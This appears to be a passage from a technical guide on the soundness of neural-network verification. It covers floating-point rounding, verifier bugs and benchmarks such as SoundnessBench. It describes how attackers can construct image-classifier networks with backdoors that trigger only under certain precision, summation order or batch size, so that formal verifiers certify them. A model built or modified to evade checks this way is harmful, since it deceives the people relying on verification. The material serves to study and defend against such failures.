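An adversarial example inside the certified set is a genuine contradiction. One possible cause is that most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while computers round. The usual 32-bit floating-point format stores 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. As a result,

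(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

A network's scores are long sums, so they can depend on the order in which the computer adds the terms. That order varies with the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch.

Rounding can also break mathematical properties of a function. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

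These errors are tiny, but an attacker can look for images where a tiny error is enough. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just certify it. This darkened image becomes the centre of the ball.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the ball with the lowest margin, which is barely above zero.
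3. Change small patches of that image at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel. Run the real network after each change and keep those that lower the margin, for up to 1,000 rounds.

The experiment used 32 MNIST images at radius 0.1 and 32 CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255, and ran the networks with five methods of computing convolutions in PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, the attack found a misclassified image inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The Winograd method, which is fast but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

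Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline centres, so their result doesn't estimate how many ordinary certificates are false. The largest margin they overcame was 0.00032. If the worst margins of certified images were spread evenly between 0 and 3, only about one image in 10,000 would have a margin that small. The danger is greater when an attacker can also choose the clean image.

Loose bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, which were borderline cases that its bounds were too loose to certify.

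Jia and Rinard had to design a network to fool CROWN. In exact arithmetic, one of the network's units is off throughout the ball, but that unit's input comes as close to zero as possible. The network compares the unit's output with a constant score of 10⁻⁷, so a slight rounding error can switch the unit on and change the label. They found such errors with all five convolution methods. An attacker could also multiply the scores by ten million at the end to make them look normal.

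Because of this amplification, verifying at a slightly larger radius than the one claimed does not guarantee robustness. If a user verifies at 0.1 and claims robustness only at 0.09999, the difference could be far too small to absorb the rounding errors in a network designed to amplify them.

### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify exploited differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's. Zombori and colleagues' 2021 attack targeted only the verifier's arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) describe it as a network designed to cause numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver, and a way to build the same design into other networks. In their tests, it caused wrong results in three verifiers, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, all of which use some form of optimisation.

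Szász and colleagues' own attack works even if the verifier makes no numerical errors. They added a backdoor to an MNIST network, controlled by a detector unit whose weights add up to

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

Adding the terms from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. This difference determines whether the backdoor changes the network's labels. On the same unaltered test images, one backdoored network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

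Three other backdoors, called Order1 to Order3, respond to the order of addition. The detector for Order3 adds

1 + 1 + … + 1 + ω − ω,

with 512 ones, where ω is 2²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁵³ for 64-bit. From left to right, the sum is 512. If the computer starts with ω instead, every 1 disappears in rounding and the sum is 0, which activates the backdoor.

The team ran the order-dependent networks in all eight combinations of two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes (one and ten images). They then tested ten combinations of verifier, precision and processor on all the backdoored networks. A combination passed only if it certified none of the first 100 test images.

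| Backdoor | Settings in which it was active | Verifier combinations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Order1 shows that merely changing how many images a network processes at once can change the result. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the network's accuracy was 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time.

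No tested setting activated Order3, so the verifiers' failure on that network indicates a risk on other computers rather than an observed contradiction. All these backdoors require an attacker who can design the network, so they matter most to someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether it is safe. For a network the user trained normally, rounding should matter mainly in borderline cases like those Jia and Rinard constructed.

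Le and Cao report, citing VNN-COMP 2025, that the same verification could also give different results on different hardware because of floating-point errors.

### Verifying the program itself

One way to address the gap between an ideal network and the program that implements it is to verify the program. General software verifiers can already analyse C code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no definite answer for the rest.

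Le and Cao cite the 3% as the share of wrong verdicts from verification tools. That share is of all the programs, including those for which the tools gave no definite answer. Roughly one in five definite answers was wrong. The tools were general software verifiers, not neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, so the figure can't be used to estimate the error rate of published robustness certificates. The errors do show that verifying the code directly was not yet a reliable alternative.

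### Bugs in verifiers

A programming mistake can also make a verifier wrong. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou returned "verified" for every query about a set of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, so the results did not expose the problem. The organisers' report later attributed the false answers to the way Marabou used an external solver.

*SoundnessBench* addresses this problem with networks that have known counterexamples. Its designers generated random inputs with 10 to 75 values and trained small networks to sort them into two classes. For half of the inputs, they chose a hidden counterexample close to the surface of the ball, with every value changed by 98% to 100% of ε. Training then had two goals:

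- **Misclassify the hidden counterexample.** The loss stops rewarding the wrong class once it leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find.
- **Resist attacks elsewhere.** At each pass through the data, PGD attacks every ball. The network trains on the results of the last 300 passes, because learning to resist only the newest attack often undid its resistance to earlier ones.

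Finally, the designers ran AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every hidden counterexample in a ball where either attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. The designers examined two networks, with radii of 0.5 and 0.2, and found that the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point. These counterexamples are an extreme case of the small basins that make PGD miss images near the limit.

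The designers gave four verifiers 100 seconds per query:

| Verifier | False "verified" answers | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting on units. Both made fewer mistakes when they split on inputs.

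The ten errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools used to calculate their bounds. The bug affected average pooling, which slides a window across the image and takes the mean at each position. auto_LiRPA treated the window as always moving by its own width, so on networks where it moved by a different distance, the library calculated wrong bounds and gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi.

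The shared bug shows that two verifiers can agree and both be wrong, so a user should check whether they depend on the same code before treating their agreement as confirmation.

An unsound verifier can still pass the benchmark. A tool that times out gives no wrong answer, and many of the queries were hard enough to cause timeouts. The networks are also small and use common layers, so the benchmark would not reveal bugs in the handling of other layers. VNN-COMP has included a version of the benchmark since 2025. Kaulen and colleagues note that every query in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any "verified" answer probably indicated a bug. The 2026 networks listed by Ladner and colleagues include one with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass that layer.

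*FocusBranch* reports another contradiction involving auto_LiRPA, which certified some images even though other tools had already found adversarial examples for them within the same pixel budget. The underlying method is sound, but the library's code for pixel budgets is written for input values between 0 and 1, and some of the networks take normalised inputs. With the usual MNIST normalisation, black becomes about −0.42 and white about 2.82, so letting a changed pixel vary only from 0 to 1 covers less than a third of the range available to an attacker.

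### Making certificates more reliable

Outward rounding protects a bound from the verifier's own rounding errors. Whenever the verifier calculates a range, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact value stays inside. Some verifiers based on bound propagation do this.

Order3 shows why outward rounding may not be enough for a deployed network. If the verifier adds the detector's terms from left to right, every intermediate sum is exact, and the range contains only 512. A computer that starts with ω gets 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier also starts with ω, outward rounding gives a range from 0 to 1,024, which contains both results. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same precision and order of addition. This guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown or varies between runs. They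 suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend specifying which implementations a verifier's certificates cover.

Another option is to make the network insensitive to rounding errors. Suppose every unit's output is a multiple of 1/16 and every weight is a multiple of 1/64. Each exact weighted sum is then a multiple of 1/1,024. If the computer's error is always less than half that step, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/1,024 gives the exact result on any hardware. Jia and Rinard point out that researchers have studied robust training much less for such quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

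Checkable proofs would expose many verifier bugs. For the two-pixel network in the section on verifiers, a proof could list the three cases that branch and bound ended with and a linear bound for each. A short, separate program could then use exact fractions to confirm that the cases cover the whole ball and that every bound is valid and positive, without repeating the search. *SoundnessBench* mentions a verifier that produces such proofs, but the method is tied to that one tool. A checked proof about exact arithmetic would also not account for the difference between the ideal network and the deployed one.

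Counterexamples are easier to check, since a user only has to run them on the deployed network. Manino and colleagues did this after translating two sets of VNN-COMP networks into C. At least one known counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 violated properties, but none of the 11 counterexamples for the other two did. A user can also test a "verified" answer on the deployed network, though this cannot confirm it. The user starts from the lowest-margin image that the verifier or an attack found in the ball, and searches around it for a counterexample, as Jia and Rinard did.

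### Checking an apparent contradiction

When an attack succeeds on a certified image, the explanation is more likely to be a mismatch between the two tests than a false proof. These checks cover the common causes, roughly from the easiest to the hardest:

1. **Set.** Measure the change in the certificate's norm, using the attacked image exactly as the network received it. A radius of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, so saving the image as an 8-bit file can round a change up to 26 levels, or 0.102, which is outside the ball.
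2. **Network.** Confirm that both programs loaded the same weights and that the network was in evaluation mode. In training mode, some layers use averages over the current batch, so one image's label can depend on the others. With randomised smoothing, test the smoothed classifier and not the base network.
3. **Preprocessing.** Run the clean image through both programs and compare the scores. If they differ by more than a tiny amount, look for differences in normalisation, colour order or file conversion.
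4. **Clipping.** Check that both programs allow the same range of pixel values. An attack that does not clip may use values that no real image can have, while a verifier that clips too tightly leaves out real images.
5. **Units.** Convert both radii to grey levels, in case someone entered one of them on the normalised scale.
6. **Label.** Check whether each program used the true label or the predicted one. The two labels differ if the network misclassifies the clean image.
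7. **Arithmetic.** Run the attacked image with the deployed hardware, precision and batch size, and again in 64-bit arithmetic. If the label is wrong only in some settings and the margin is within about 0.0001 of zero, rounding is the likely cause. If the margin is clearly negative in every setting, suspect a bug in the verifier.

The attacked image can then help locate the bug. It lies in the ball, so each unit's value on that image should fall within the range the verifier calculated for that unit. If the verifier did not split the query into cases, the user can compare the values with the ranges layer by layer. The calculation went wrong at the first layer where a value falls clearly outside its range. If the verifier did split the query, the user can make the same comparison in the case that contains the attacked image.
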